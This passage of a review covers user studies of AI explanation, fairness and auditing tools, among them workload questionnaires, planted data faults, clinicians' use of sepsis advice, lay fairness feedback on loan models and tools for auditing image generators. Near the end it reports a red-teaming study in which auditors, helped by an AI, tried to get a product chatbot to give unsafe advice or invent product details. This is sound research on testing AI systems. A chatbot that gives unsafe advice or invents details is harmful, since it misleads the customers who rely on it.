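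The experiment is less damaging than it first appears, because the two versions may have felt similar. The fast version took twice as many steps, but each step lasted half as long, so people spent about 5.9 seconds on each letter, compared with 5.6 in the slow version. Some may also have found waiting for the slow version just as tiresome as missing letters in the fast one.

The design also made a difference between the versions hard to detect, because each participant tried only one and had nothing similar to compare the strange keyboard with. Babaei and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and Hart and Staveland had anticipated it. Hart and Staveland thought people rate workload by comparing a task with similar experiences rather than against a fixed internal standard, and recommended showing them examples of easy and hard tasks first.

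People do rate harder tasks as more work when they can compare versions. Kuo and colleagues had 162 people do one of three computer tasks: writing an email, shopping on a website or questioning a chatbot to solve a mystery. Each person did an ordinary version and two deliberately harder versions, in varying order. One harder version of the shopping site showed item names only when the cursor was over them. In all three tasks, people rated the workload of both harder versions significantly higher than that of the ordinary one.

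These results support using NASA-TLX to compare versions of a tool that the same people have tried. It is also quick, as participants gave the six ratings in less than a minute in Hart and Staveland's work. The ratings were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.83 when Hart and Staveland repeated one experiment after four weeks.

### What "acceptable" workload means

Nakao and colleagues judged FairHIL's workload "acceptable" without a second version to compare it with. Published scores would have been a poor standard because they vary widely. Babaei and colleagues cite Hertzum's review of 556 papers, in which the average score was 42 out of 100 but varied with the technology, field and region. In another review they cite, scores ranged from 6 to 89. Two groups who only had to wait still gave average scores of 12 and 15.

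A score below 42 therefore shows only that people reported less workload than the average participant in a very mixed collection of studies. Loan officers might still be unable to sustain this workload every day, and there is no general threshold for excessive workload. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* describes its mean of 7.00 out of 21 as "low", although mental demand averaged 11.89 and effort 10.61. The mean is low partly because physical demand averaged only 2.72, which is a poor measure of how hard it is to design a fairness test.

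A better baseline would be the way the bank's staff already do the work. Half the loan officers could look for unfair patterns in a spreadsheet and then in FairHIL, while the other half used the two in the opposite order. They should work in silence, since thinking aloud can raise workload. If they rated their workload at 60 with the spreadsheet and 45 with FairHIL, the bank would have some reason to think the tool made the job easier.

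A lower workload does not necessarily mean better work. Hart and Staveland point out that people can reduce their workload by lowering their standards or leaving part of the task undone. A loan officer who uses FairHIL to open twenty pairs of similar applications and asks why the bank treated them differently works much harder than one who only glances at the overall acceptance rate, but is more likely to find a problem. A fairness tool that makes people look more carefully might well increase mental demand, while a tool that presents a reassuring number could reduce it and make their decisions worse.

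### Why feeling successful is not task success

Nakao and colleagues thought that participants' good ratings of their own performance showed that using FairHIL had been worth the effort. In most of the flying and tracking tasks for which Hart and Staveland designed the performance scale, researchers could also measure how well people had done. FairHIL participants had no correct answer to reach as they explored the tool, so they may have judged their success by whether they had found their way around the screens.

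Suppose two loan officers examine the same data, which contains an unfair gap between two groups. One misses the gap, is satisfied that the bank has treated everyone equally, and rates their own performance near "good". The other finds the gap but is unsure whether the bank could defend it, and gives a middling rating. The first officer scores higher on the performance scale, even though only the second succeeded at the task.

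Because performance is one of the six scales, unjustified confidence also lowers the overall workload score. P12 gave the best possible rating for performance. If P12 had felt like a complete failure and rated everything else the same, the raw score would have risen from 8.17 to 11.5. A low workload score may therefore partly reflect overconfidence caused by an explanation.

The team that studied P12 tested participants' understanding as well as asking for their opinions. After the workload questionnaire, participants answered ten multiple-choice questions about fairness concepts and scored an average of 88.9 out of 100. This is direct evidence that most of them understood the concepts by the end of the session. Because there was no test beforehand, the score cannot show how much of that understanding came from the session. A good score also does not mean that a participant's own criteria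 would catch unfair treatment in a real bank.

### Usefulness ratings

In the other FairHIL questionnaire, participants rated their agreement with five statements. It resembles a long-established questionnaire based on the technology acceptance model (TAM), which measures how useful and easy to use people think a technology is. Researchers use such ratings partly to predict whether people will adopt the technology.

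The layout of these questionnaires may matter less than the layout of NASA-TLX. In *Comparison of Four TAM Item Formats*, 546 people rated IBM Notes, an email and calendar program, using one of four versions of the questionnaire. The versions differed in whether the answers had labels or numbers and in whether the scale increased from left to right or right to left. Neither difference had a significant effect on the scores.

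A more serious problem is that participants rated FairHIL on first impressions. A loan officer might agree that it gave enough detail, then discover a month later that it lacked something essential for a certain kind of loan.

All five statements were also favourable to FairHIL, which would raise its scores if some participants tended to agree with any statement they were given. Researchers can reduce this effect by including some unfavourable statements, such as "The prototype left out information I needed", and reverse-scoring them. People who agree with both a statement and its opposite then score near the middle.

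Finally, people can find wrong information useful. If the causal graph seems to confirm a loan officer's mistaken belief, the officer may honestly rate the tool highly for supporting the way they reason.

### Pleasing the researcher

Participants may also give high ratings to be polite. In *"Yours is Better!"* (2012), Dell and colleagues measured this bias through 450 interviews in Bangalore, India. People were about two and a half times as likely to prefer a technology if they believed the interviewer had developed it, even when the alternative was identical, and five times as likely when the interviewer was a foreign researcher who needed a translator. They preferred the interviewer's version even after the researchers had made it obviously worse.

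In the FairHIL sessions, too, a researcher presented the tool and asked for opinions of it. Participants also knew that their employer was involved, and criticising a fairness tool may feel uncomfortably close to criticising fairness. But bank staff are in a stronger position than many of the people Dell and colleagues interviewed, and several FairHIL participants did complain about the fairness measures. The Bangalore figures therefore cannot be used to work out how much to subtract from the ratings at the bank.

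Politeness bias affects some kinds of evidence more than others. General praise is easy to give, so "fantastic" is weak evidence that a tool works. Specific complaints are harder to explain as politeness, and politeness is also unlikely to be why some loan officers misunderstood the word "target". The problems that participants revealed in the FairHIL sessions are therefore more credible than their ratings of usefulness.

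Researchers can make it easier for participants to criticize a tool by having someone outside the design team run the session and by collecting ratings anonymously. They can also show participants two designs without revealing which is the research team's. Having participants use both designs also provides the comparison that workload ratings need, since they can rate the workload and usefulness of each.

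### Forecasting scores with simulated users

Kuo and colleagues tried to predict NASA-TLX ratings before anyone had used a design. They had AI agents, running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, estimate the ratings for the email, shopping and chatbot tasks that their 162 participants did. Some agents only read the materials for a task, while others carried it out, for example by clicking through the shopping site. The researchers also varied whether the agent was told to answer as an AI or to imagine being a person.

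The forecasts came closest to people's ratings when the agent imagined being a person and did the task itself. In the chatbot task, the correlation reached 0.83. That figure probably overstates how well the agents can compare designs. It was calculated from 54 pairs of average ratings, from nine scenarios with six scales each, so an agent could achieve some of the correlation just by knowing that computer tasks require more mental than physical effort.

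The agents recognised that both harder versions of each task involved more work than the ordinary one, but they often disagreed with people about which was worse. On the shopping site, people found a layout that hid information more demanding than a purchase with extra steps and restrictions, while the agents rated these the other way round. The agents also reversed people's order in the email task, although the difference between people's ratings there was only marginally significant.

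A designer choosing between two layouts for a fairness tool needs to know this order. Kuo and colleagues suggest using forecasts to improve a design before testing it with participants, not to replace user studies. For instance, an agent might flag that a loan officer would have to open three panels to compare two applications. The people in the experiment were online workers doing everyday tasks, so it is unknown whether the agent's forecasts would match loan officers' ratings.

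## Studies of explanation tools with professionals

Researchers can plant known mistakes in the data and watch whether people notice them, to test whether people believe a misleading chart, which ratings of usefulness and workload cannot show. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Interpreting Interpretability*, an early study of explanation tools with data scientists.

### Planted mistakes

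Kaur's team, from Microsoft and the University of Michigan, first interviewed six data scientists about problems they often met at work. The researchers then observed eleven data scientists at a large technology company. Each received a notebook of code containing US census data from 1994, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and an explanation tool. Five participants used SHAP. The other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which people can inspect directly because it adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

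score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(education) + f₃(hours worked) + …

The tool draws each contribution as a chart, so a user can see how the score changes with age, for instance.

The researchers built four of the common problems into the data and raised two more through their questions:

| Problem | How it appeared in the study | Noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age replaced with 38, the average, for 10% of the high earners | 4 |
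| Duplicate categories | Three names for federal employees | 1 |
| Redundant features | Education included twice, in different forms | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours grouped as 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 |
| Outdated data | A question about whether the model would work on current data | 10 |
| Too few examples | A question about how to improve the model using 20 of its errors | 8 |

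Participants got credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or for saying they would run more tests. Even so, they noticed the four faults in the data only 11 times out of 44 chances. They did much better on the two questions (18 out of 22), probably because general professional knowledge was enough to answer them.

The false ages show how an error in the data can look like a real pattern. Suppose 25 people in a dataset are really 38, and 8 of them (32%) are high earners. If 25 high earners of other ages are also recorded as 38, the share rises to 33 out of 50, or 66%. The model learns that 38-year-olds are unusually likely to be high earners, and the age chart shows a spike. One participant saw the spike, could not explain it, and still concluded that it "makes sense". Another ran a statistical test, found that its result for age matched SHAP's, and then gave the highest possible confidence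 ratings. But the test used the same altered data, so the results would have matched whether or not the pattern was real.

Because the researchers had planted the false ages, they could identify both remarks as errors; otherwise, they might have coded the remarks as praise for the tool. They could also compare participants' confidence with their performance. On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 but noticed only about 2.5 of the six problems.

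Every participant used a tool, so the study cannot show whether the charts made people less careful or whether they would have missed the same faults in a spreadsheet. The questions may also have steered them, since someone asked about the relationship between age and income could reasonably describe the chart rather than question the data behind it.

### Scrambled explanations

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names in the explanations so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they did not rate it as significantly less ready for deployment. Across all groups, about two-thirds of participants rated the model favourably for deployment.

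GAM users read the charts more accurately than SHAP users and reported a lower workload. People with more machine learning experience also read the charts more accurately. More experience was weakly correlated with lower confidence in the explanations (−0.17) and in the model (−0.27).

*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (2026), a later review that includes 20 papers on explainability, reports that explanations increased trust in several studies but not in others. Some explanations also slowed people down or added to their mental load. The 2020 results are therefore best read as a warning that professionals can trust explanations too much, not as an estimate of how often they do.

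### Clinicians who negotiate

People can also become more confident in an AI system without following its advice more often. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) found this in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, a study of 24 intensive-care clinicians. The clinicians thought aloud while deciding how to treat real cases of sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection.

Their recommendations came from an existing model called the AI Clinician. It uses vital signs and laboratory results to assign a patient to one of 750 states. For each four-hour period, it recommends one of 25 treatments, each combining one of five levels of intravenous fluids with one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

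Explanations made the clinicians regard the AI as more useful and feel more confident in their own decisions. They did not appear to affect how often the clinicians agreed with its recommendations. From the think-aloud recordings, Sivaraman and colleagues identified four patterns of behaviour:

- **Ignore:** the recommendation did not affect any of the clinician's decisions.
- **Consider:** the clinician either accepted or overrode each recommendation as a whole.
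- **Negotiate:** the clinician weighed the parts of a recommendation separately and followed or adjusted them.
- **Rely:** the clinician accepted at least part of the recommendation in every decision.

For example, the AI might recommend a large amount of fluid and a moderate dose of vasopressors. A clinician might give the fluid but wait to see whether the patient's blood pressure recovers before starting the vasopressors. A simple measure of agreement would count this as a rejection, but the recording could show which part the clinician accepted and why.

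The study cannot show whether negotiating led to better treatment, because doctors often cannot know which treatment is best for an individual patient with sepsis. The AI Clinician was also imperfect. Critics had objected that its recommendations often departed from what clinicians understood to be good care, so rejecting them was not necessarily a mistake.

### The conditions in lending

Clinicians in a study can overrule an AI system without consequences, but whether loan staff can do so at work may depend on the bank's rules and on what happens to people who make mistakes. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, investigated these conditions in German consumer lending. They held a roundtable with 13 experts, then interviewed 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders. The others included debt counsellors and representatives of the financial regulator and of Schufa,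 a credit agency. The researchers did not test an explanation tool, but their findings help explain when staff could act on one.

The lenders' systems gave traffic-light recommendations. Green meant front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red meant they should reject it. Yellow meant the system could not decide, so a risk analyst reviewed the application and had considerable freedom to reach a different conclusion. An explanation might therefore be most useful to the analyst, who handles the doubtful cases and has the authority to decide them.

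Front-desk staff could sometimes bypass the system when the application form did not fit a customer's circumstances. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension was due to start. The payment was enough to live on until then, but the system treated him as having no income. SHAP might correctly show that income was the main reason for a red light, but the adviser would still need to know about the severance payment to see that the recommendation was wrong.

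Züger and colleagues also identified pressures that a one-hour test of a tool would miss. Staff may take more risks if their bonuses depend on how much they lend rather than on how accurate their forecasts are. Staff who fear serious consequences for a wrong decision may be less willing to depart from the recommendation. A study in which mistakes have no consequences could therefore overestimate how often loan officers would act on an explanation that made them doubt the system.

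These conditions also matter legally. Züger and colleagues cite a European Court of Justice ruling that a decision can count as fully automated even if a person is involved, provided that the person "draws strongly" on the system's output. Their interviewees insisted that people made the final decisions, but the researchers had only descriptions of the work and did not observe how often staff disagreed with the system.

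### Which explanations financial staff prefer

Other researchers have asked financial staff what kind of explanation they would like. Maathuis, Stalenhoef and colleagues (2026), in *Designing effective explainable AI*, showed designs to three loan underwriters and three insurance consultants who assessed possible fraud. The designs covered four types of explanation:

- the features that counted most
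- changes that would reverse the decision
- similar past cases
- the rules that the system had applied

There were usually five designs of each type. Participants compared them two at a time, then rated each one on 11 criteria, such as usefulness, clarity and conciseness. At both companies, people tended to prefer designs they rated as easy to use (correlations of about 0.5). Conciseness correlated more strongly with preference at the insurer (0.56) than at the lender (0.26). All 1,287 ratings behind these results came from six people, so one person's taste could change the correlations considerably.

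Participants' preferences also did not always match their ratings. In 10 of 24 cases, the participant preferred a design other than the one they had given the highest total rating. Eight of these cases were at the insurer. Either the ratings left out something that mattered to the participants, or their opinions were not very stable.

The researchers then showed the designs to two consultants, a compliance officer and a developer, who divided an imaginary $100 among the designs of each type. Among the designs that showed similar past cases, they favoured the one that both groups of financial staff had ranked last. A bank that let only its compliance officers and developers choose an explanation might therefore pick one that its underwriters disliked.

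Even the underwriters' preferences would not show which design led to better decisions. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, 22 clinicians diagnosed lung disease with a conversational AI system. They trusted highlighted text most and chose it most often as their favourite format, but their diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between formats.

### Several explanations side by side

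Explanation methods can disagree about the same model, and a user who sees only one will not notice. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) built a tool to show these disagreements. Its heatmaps show how LIME and two versions of SHAP weigh different values of each feature. Squares on the heatmaps show how many of the model's decision rules involve those values. In a well-known set of German credit data, for example, LIME and both versions of SHAP agreed about the effect of an applicant's other instalment plans, but the rules indicated the opposite effect.

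Two visualisation experts and one weather data expert tried XALIGN in individual think-aloud interviews. After practising with the credit data, they examined a model that classified events by whether ice in the clouds appeared in a weather simulation, in real observations or in both.

All three participants said they could identify the important features, would use the tool on other data, and expected it to help them avoid trusting a model too much. Only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. They explained that the tool showed which features mattered but not how those features worked together.

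The expectation about trust remains untested. LIME and both versions of SHAP largely agreed on the weather data, so the specialists had little chance to notice a conflict. The study also had no other tool for comparison and no misleading explanation like those in Kaur's survey. Including such an explanation would have shown whether the side-by-side view made people suspicious when they should have been.

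### Explanations that a model writes

AI models can also explain their answers in ordinary sentences. People can't misread a chart in this case, but they still have to check whether the explanation is true. In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI practitioners and researchers about how they check such explanations. Five worked at large technology companies, two were professors and two were doctoral students. Three of the nine had not judged explanations directly and drew on similar work, such as evaluating translations.

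All nine participants said automated scoring was becoming popular. The industry researchers almost always used it because they had too little time for human reviewers. One said their team inspected only a sample of the explanations, which was "not very satisfactory". Academics were more willing to have people judge some of the explanations. One professor compared these judgements with the automated scores before relying on the scores for the rest.

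Participants agreed that what makes an explanation good depends on the task, though five named factual accuracy as a useful measure. They found the scores hard to interpret and wanted to see how a system calculated them.

Hossain and colleagues then built a tool for exploring such scores and tested it with explanations from a model that answered questions about images. In one example, the model wrongly answered that two solutions had the same concentration of green particles. Its explanation still received a perfect score for how strongly it supported that answer over the alternatives, so a high score of this kind does not show that the answer is correct.

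Sixteen people, mostly doctoral students, spent ten minutes with the new tool and ten with a spreadsheet-like interface, searching for faulty explanations and questionable scores. On average, they flagged 2.4 examples with the tool and 1.7 with the spreadsheet, and reported almost the same workload for both. But the researchers did not check whether the flagged examples were faulty, so some of the increase could be false alarms. Planting explanations with known errors would have let them count correct detections and false alarms separately.

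### Charts that people misread

Professionals in very different jobs had trouble understanding the numbers and shapes in explanations. In Kaur's survey, fewer than 6% of participants could accurately describe the scores on a chart explaining a single prediction, and more than half did not understand them at all. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions rather than each feature's contribution to a prediction.

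The data scientists in the FairHIL study also wanted to know what range of fairness scores to expect. Participants in the finance workshop could not tell what the highest possible value was or whether the designers had adjusted the values to a common scale. One participant in the ExCritique comparison asked for examples showing what scores of 0.5 or near zero meant. People with and without technical backgrounds made these complaints, so designers cannot assume that experts will work out a scale for themselves.

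Some misunderstandings depend on the user's background. The weather expert found it harder than the visualisation experts to connect XALIGN's squares with its heatmaps. A large square means that many rules use a feature, but some of those rules may apply to very few cases and barely affect the predictions. Loan officers using FairHIL had similar trouble with technical words such as "target".

Users can also like a design that misleads them. The insurance consultants' favourite design for showing similar cases drew the boundary between decisions as a wavy line, and they rated it 4.7 out of 5 on average for both ease of understanding and trustworthiness. In the later workshop, however, the wavy line caused confusion because it suggested a gradual, uncertain boundary, while the model sorted cases into strict categories.

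### Trust and prior belief

Some people trusted explanations for reasons largely unrelated to their content. One data scientist in Kaur's study reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". In the German interviews, some staff who worked closely with the credit system called it AI, although managers explained that it followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning. Züger and colleagues concluded that even people directly involved in lending sometimes greatly overestimated what these systems could do.

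People also judged explanations by whether they fitted what they already believed. An AI practitioner in the ExCritique interviews said they trusted a score if it was "aligned with my judgment". A participant in Kaur's survey saw scrambled explanations and still thought it made "actual sense" that a person's college education, full-time private-sector job, marriage and being white indicated a high income. The FairHIL loan officer who described the causal graph as "like a confirmation" may have reasoned the same way.

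Professionals are sometimes right to compare an explanation with what they already know. The adviser who knew about the severance payment had good reason to reject the system's estimate of the customer's income. But another German adviser described colleagues who refused a sound application because a customer in the same industry had once defaulted. In both cases, professionals used their experience to overrule a rating, and an explanation of the rating would not by itself show whether their judgement was better.

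The studies also suggest that professions differ in how they use these tools. Clinicians accepted parts of a recommendation, while many of Kaur's data scientists accepted a chart without questioning it. This may be because clinicians, like loan staff, often know facts about a person that the model lacks, whereas data scientists usually have to decide whether a whole model is fit for use. However, the groups used different tools for different tasks, so the contrast could have other causes.

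### Observed behaviour and stated opinion

The studies differ in how much they recorded of what people did, as opposed to what people said about themselves or the tool:

| Study | Observed behaviour | Stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kaur and colleagues | Noticing planted faults, reading charts | Trust, confidence, readiness to deploy the model |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | Treatment choices in test cases | Usefulness of the AI, confidence in decisions |
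| Züger and colleagues | None | Accounts of lending work |
| Maathuis and colleagues | None with a working tool | Preferences and ratings |
| Kathirgamanathan and colleagues | Interpreting the display aloud | Understanding, expected use and trust |
| Hossain and colleagues, interviews | None | Accounts of how people judge explanations |
| Hossain and colleagues, comparison | Examples opened and flagged | Understanding, workload, preferences |

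The evidence that data scientists can miss serious faults while feeling confident is relatively strong because Kaur's team knew which faults were there. The evidence that clinicians accept advice in parts also comes from what they did, although their reasons come from what they said aloud. The evidence is weaker for the preference for concise explanations in finance, which is based on the opinions of a handful of people, and for XALIGN's protection against unwarranted trust, which is based on three people's expectations.

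Stated opinion is still the right evidence for some questions. Only the underwriters can say which design they find pleasant to use, and an interview may be the best way to learn why an adviser bypassed a system. Interviews are weaker evidence of how often advisers do so, which banks could check in their own records by counting how often staff overrule a red or green light. They could also count how many of the loans approved against a red light later default.

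## Studies of fairness and auditing tools

Model builders usually follow convention when deciding what counts as unfair. Luo and colleagues report that AI experts tend to check legally protected features and choose fairness measures that are popular and easy to calculate. Some use their organisation's standard measures or reuse those from an earlier evaluation. Researchers do much the same, and nearly half of the published studies on reducing unfairness rely on a single measure.

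Poor upkeep is a bigger problem than a shortage of fairness software. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) reports that one toolkit, IBM's AI Fairness 360, offers more than 70 measures. But developers were still actively maintaining only 20 of the 62 open-source fairness projects Mim listed. A bank that relied on one of the other 42 might have to fix the software's faults itself.

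### Recommendations or free exploration

*Understanding User Sensemaking in Machine Learning Fairness Assessment Systems* (Gu, Yan and Rzeszotarski, 2021) compared three fairness tools that differ in how much of the search for bias they leave to the user. AI Fairness 360 checks a dataset automatically and reports the results. Silva gives users a causal graph and lets them pick features, form groups and compare measures. Google's What-If Tool is in between. Twelve undergraduates each used two of the tools, thinking aloud as they looked for bias in well-known datasets on income, university admissions and reoffending. A researcher reminded them to talk after 15 seconds of silence but gave no hints.

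The researchers drew a diagram of each session to show how one idea led to the next. AI Fairness 360 users mostly went through its results in order. Silva users repeatedly picked a suspicious feature in the causal graph, checked it against the fairness measures, and returned to the graph with a new idea. One of them tested 14 hypotheses and reached a conclusion that contradicted their initial assumptions. What-If users tried several ideas but seldom connected them. One planned to start with the features they thought were biased, then spent the rest of the session on age.

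Participants formed an average of 5.4 hypotheses with Silva, 3.9 with What-If and 2 with AI Fairness 360. The Silva figure needs caution because Gu and colleagues give the same mean and standard deviation for the number of groups that Silva users formed in an earlier study.

It is less clear that exploration led to better answers. Gu and colleagues report a "false discovery rate" of 0.54 for Silva, 0.75 for AI Fairness 360 and 0.89 for What-If, and treat the lowest figure as the best. That fits the term's usual meaning, the share of findings that are wrong, but they define it as the share of features that participants labelled correctly, which would make Silva the worst. Their reanalysis of the earlier study is easier to interpret. Among people who changed their minds about which features were biased, those using Silva gave more correct answers than those using AI Fairness 360, but still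 only about half a correct answer each on average (0.53 against 0.07).

Participants had mixed opinions of Silva, the tool that made them think more. Six of its eight users rated the causal graph highly, but two of the eight misunderstood it and did poorly on the survey questions. Three of the eight found exploration confusing and preferred the other tool they had tried. One liked AI Fairness 360 because it "wasn't trial-and-error". Yet only three of the 12 participants were satisfied with the automatic recommendations.

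### Choosing a measure

People who don't work in AI can also choose fairness measures if someone explains the options. In 2021, Cheng and colleagues built a tool for parents and social workers to judge a model that predicted child maltreatment. According to *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023), people explored the model's decisions on individual cases, then picked from measures that the interface explained. Luo and colleagues add that participants had only three group measures to choose from and tended to prefer the same one for every protected feature.

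Luo and colleagues offered their 30 lay participants a wider choice in the credit-rating study. For each feature that participants thought important, they could pick from eight group and individual measures or describe their own. The researchers analysed the choices of 26 people, who made 128 pairs of a feature and a measure:

| Measure | What it requires | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | The same answer if only this feature had been different | 31 |
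| Participant's own definition | Usually a combination of existing measures | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | Equal acceptance rates among people who truly qualify | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | Equal acceptance rates among people who are alike in a relevant way, such as loan amount | 18 |
| Consistency | Similar answers for similar people | 18 |
| Equalised odds | Equal acceptance rates among those who qualify, and among those who don't | 10 |

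That leaves only three choices for all the other measures, including plain statistical parity, which Luo and colleagues say AI experts commonly choose.

Twenty of the 26 participants used different fairness measures for different features. They often chose counterfactual fairness for age and for having a telephone because they thought neither should affect the decision. For the number of dependents, some preferred conditional statistical parity. One reasoned that a bank would need to check whether an applicant with many dependents also had a higher salary or more savings.

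Participants also set the most unfairness they would accept for each pair. Their limits were strict, averaging 6% for counterfactual fairness on age and 3.2% for equalised odds on foreign workers. Luo and colleagues contrast this with the usual allowance of 10 percentage points between groups. The comparison is loose, because a limit on counterfactual fairness concerns how many individual answers would change rather than the gap between two acceptance rates. The wording may also have encouraged low answers, since the researcher asked for the "maximum level of unfairness" people would accept and explained that 0% meant a perfectly fair result. Few people would volunteer to accept much unfairness, especially when a strict limit has no consequences for them, whereas a bank would have to weigh it against accuracy and other fairness measures.

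Luo and colleagues conclude that all the participants understood the tasks, but they didn't test this. One participant wrongly thought that a model that satisfied either counterfactual fairness or consistency would also satisfy the other. A model can ignore gender completely and still accept one applicant while rejecting another whose income is a few euros lower. Nine participants said that understanding the measures took considerable time and effort.

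### Correcting a loan model

Members of the FairHIL team have also tried letting lay people correct a model without choosing a measure first. In earlier workshops, lay participants discussed four invented loan applications, two of which were very similar but had opposite outcomes. The team used their comments to design a tool for an online study of 388 people. *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues, 2021) reports the results.

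The model was trained on 1,000 real loan decisions and was less fair than those decisions. The disparate impact ratio between foreigners and citizens fell from 0.854 in the original data, which passes the 0.8 threshold, to 0.718 in the model's decisions. Participants, who did not know this, had 20 minutes to explore 300 applications, mark decisions as fair or unfair, and suggest how much weight each feature should have. On average, they marked about 28 decisions as fair and seven as unfair.

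When participants were asked afterwards how they had judged fairness, 26% mentioned affordability, 16% equality of opportunity and 15% individual fairness. Many said they had found no systematic error. Still, they called 24% of the decisions on foreigners' applications unfair, compared with 16% for citizens. Nakao and colleagues conclude that participants seemed able to identify the problem. But 58% of the "unfair" marks were for citizens the model had accepted and only 14% were for foreigners it had rejected, so many participants may have been looking for loans the bank should not have made.

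When the researchers averaged everyone's suggested weights, the ratio rose from 0.718 to 0.814, just above the threshold. They then tested the suggestions of each of the 230 people who had changed any weights. Exactly half improved the ratio and half made it worse. The two halves differed in the weights they gave to features such as credit risk and type of loan, but not significantly in the weight they gave to nationality. Those who made the model fairer to foreigners may therefore have done so by accident.

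The researchers also grouped participants by how their countries score in a survey of national cultures. People from countries that score high on avoiding uncertainty marked more decisions as unfair (7.4 on average, against 4.5). But 345 of the 388 participants came from Europe, so this pattern may not hold elsewhere.

Taka and colleagues followed this up with a more complex model and public data. In their first study, 58 lay people judged loan decisions for 20 minutes without seeing the effect of their feedback. In the second, 66 people used a model that was retrained after each piece of feedback. They could see how two fairness measures changed and undo their last step. If someone called a decision unfair, the researchers reversed it and added the application to the training data.

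They also trained models on everyone's feedback combined. The table shows the disparate impact ratio between the groups with the lowest and highest acceptance rates:

| Model | Gender | Marital status | Age | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, before feedback | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 66.6% |
| First study, decisions marked unfair | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 65.0% |
| Second study, before feedback | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 69.9% |
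| Second study, decisions marked unfair | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 69.2% |
| Second study, with suggested weights too | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 68.0% |

In the first study, all three ratios improved slightly. In the second, only the ratio for marital status improved, and adding the suggested weights made all three ratios worse than before. Participants in the second study saw only their own version of the model, not the combined one. In those versions too, the ratio for age worsened by about 6 to 7% on average, while the average odds difference for age improved.

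Honest feedback can move a fairness measure in either direction. Suppose a bank accepts 60 of 100 applicants in one group and 45 of 100 in another, a ratio of 0.75. A participant judges five of the acceptances unfair because the applicants could not afford their loans. If all five are in the first group, reversing the decisions raises the ratio to 45 / 55, or 0.82, which passes the 0.8 threshold. If they are all in the second group, it lowers the ratio to 40 / 60, or 0.67, even though the participant applied the same standard.

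Participants in the second study had also said beforehand what they thought fairness meant. Thirty-one of the 66 chose the statement that people should be treated the same whether or not the law protects them, which Taka and colleagues link to counterfactual fairness. Twenty-five chose not disadvantaging protected groups, and nine chose treating similar people the same way. Both measures on the screen compared groups, so neither matched the definition that almost half the participants had chosen.

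### Auditing generative AI

An image generator or chatbot can produce endless different outputs, unlike a loan model, which gives one of two answers. People audit such a system by trying many inputs and looking for biased, harmful or otherwise faulty results. Huang, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built *Vipera*, a tool for auditing image generators. An auditor might request pictures of a doctor and ask the tool to label each doctor's gender. A chart then shows how many are men. Vipera also arranges the contents of the pictures in a diagram called a scene graph, and an AI model suggests further things to check, such as pictures of nurses.

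The researchers tested these features by comparing versions of the tool with and without them. All 24 participants, 20 students and four expert auditors, started with a basic version. Half then used a version with the scene graph, and the other half used one with AI suggestions. Everyone finished with the full tool. Participants had 15 minutes with each version to find as much as they could about the same image generator, and they thought aloud as they worked.

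Participants checked the most criteria with the full tool and rated their own performance higher than with the basic version. They also saved less evidence, an average of 0.8 charts or images per request, compared with 1.2. Huang and colleagues suggest that AI support may have shifted participants' attention from recording findings to exploring. But participants always used the full tool last, so practice could explain the extra criteria, and they may have saved less evidence because they had already found the obvious faults. The researchers kept the order fixed because they worried that people who had tried the full tool first would judge the basic one by what it lacked. Giving each version to different people would have avoided both problems but required more participants.

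AI suggestions supplied 78% of the criteria in the full version but only 51% of the requests for pictures, so people kept more control over what to generate than over what to check. Many noticed that the AI had labelled pictures wrongly, but only about half of those tried to fix the labels or have them redone. Many ended up trusting the wrong results.

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a chatbot that recommends products. Their 71 auditors tried to make the chatbot fail, for example by getting it to give unsafe advice or invent product details. Each worked both with and without an AI that suggested messages to send, pointed out possible failures in the replies and drafted a report. With its help, the average share of successful attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individual auditors tried a wider range of attacks. But the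 auditors often accepted the AI's assessments and reports with few changes.

Suggesting something to try seems to give auditors more to examine, while a ready-made verdict gives them a reason to stop looking. This may be why recommendations were associated with less exploration in Gu's study, and AI suggestions with more exploration in Vipera. AI Fairness 360 reported what was biased, while Vipera mostly proposed further tests. However, Park and colleagues found that suggestions could also narrow what auditors tried next.

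Park and colleagues also showed the audit results to four professionals who work on responsible AI, in think-aloud sessions and interviews. Besides a summary of failures, they wanted to know which areas the auditors had covered, how each finding had come about, and whether they could repeat a successful attack after developers had tried to fix the fault. They also thought the auditing AI itself needed testing. A study limited to whether auditors liked the tool could easily miss these concerns, which come from people who have to act on an audit.

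### What students can stand in for

Students are a reasonable substitute for beginners. The students in the Vipera study rated their familiarity with AI auditing at about 3 out of 5, and many used image generators themselves. If they can't understand the scene graph, other new users probably can't either. Students can also show how a feature changes behaviour, since they are probably not the only users who tend to leave wrong labels uncorrected. Companies sometimes invite ordinary users to audit their systems, and young, educated users might take part.

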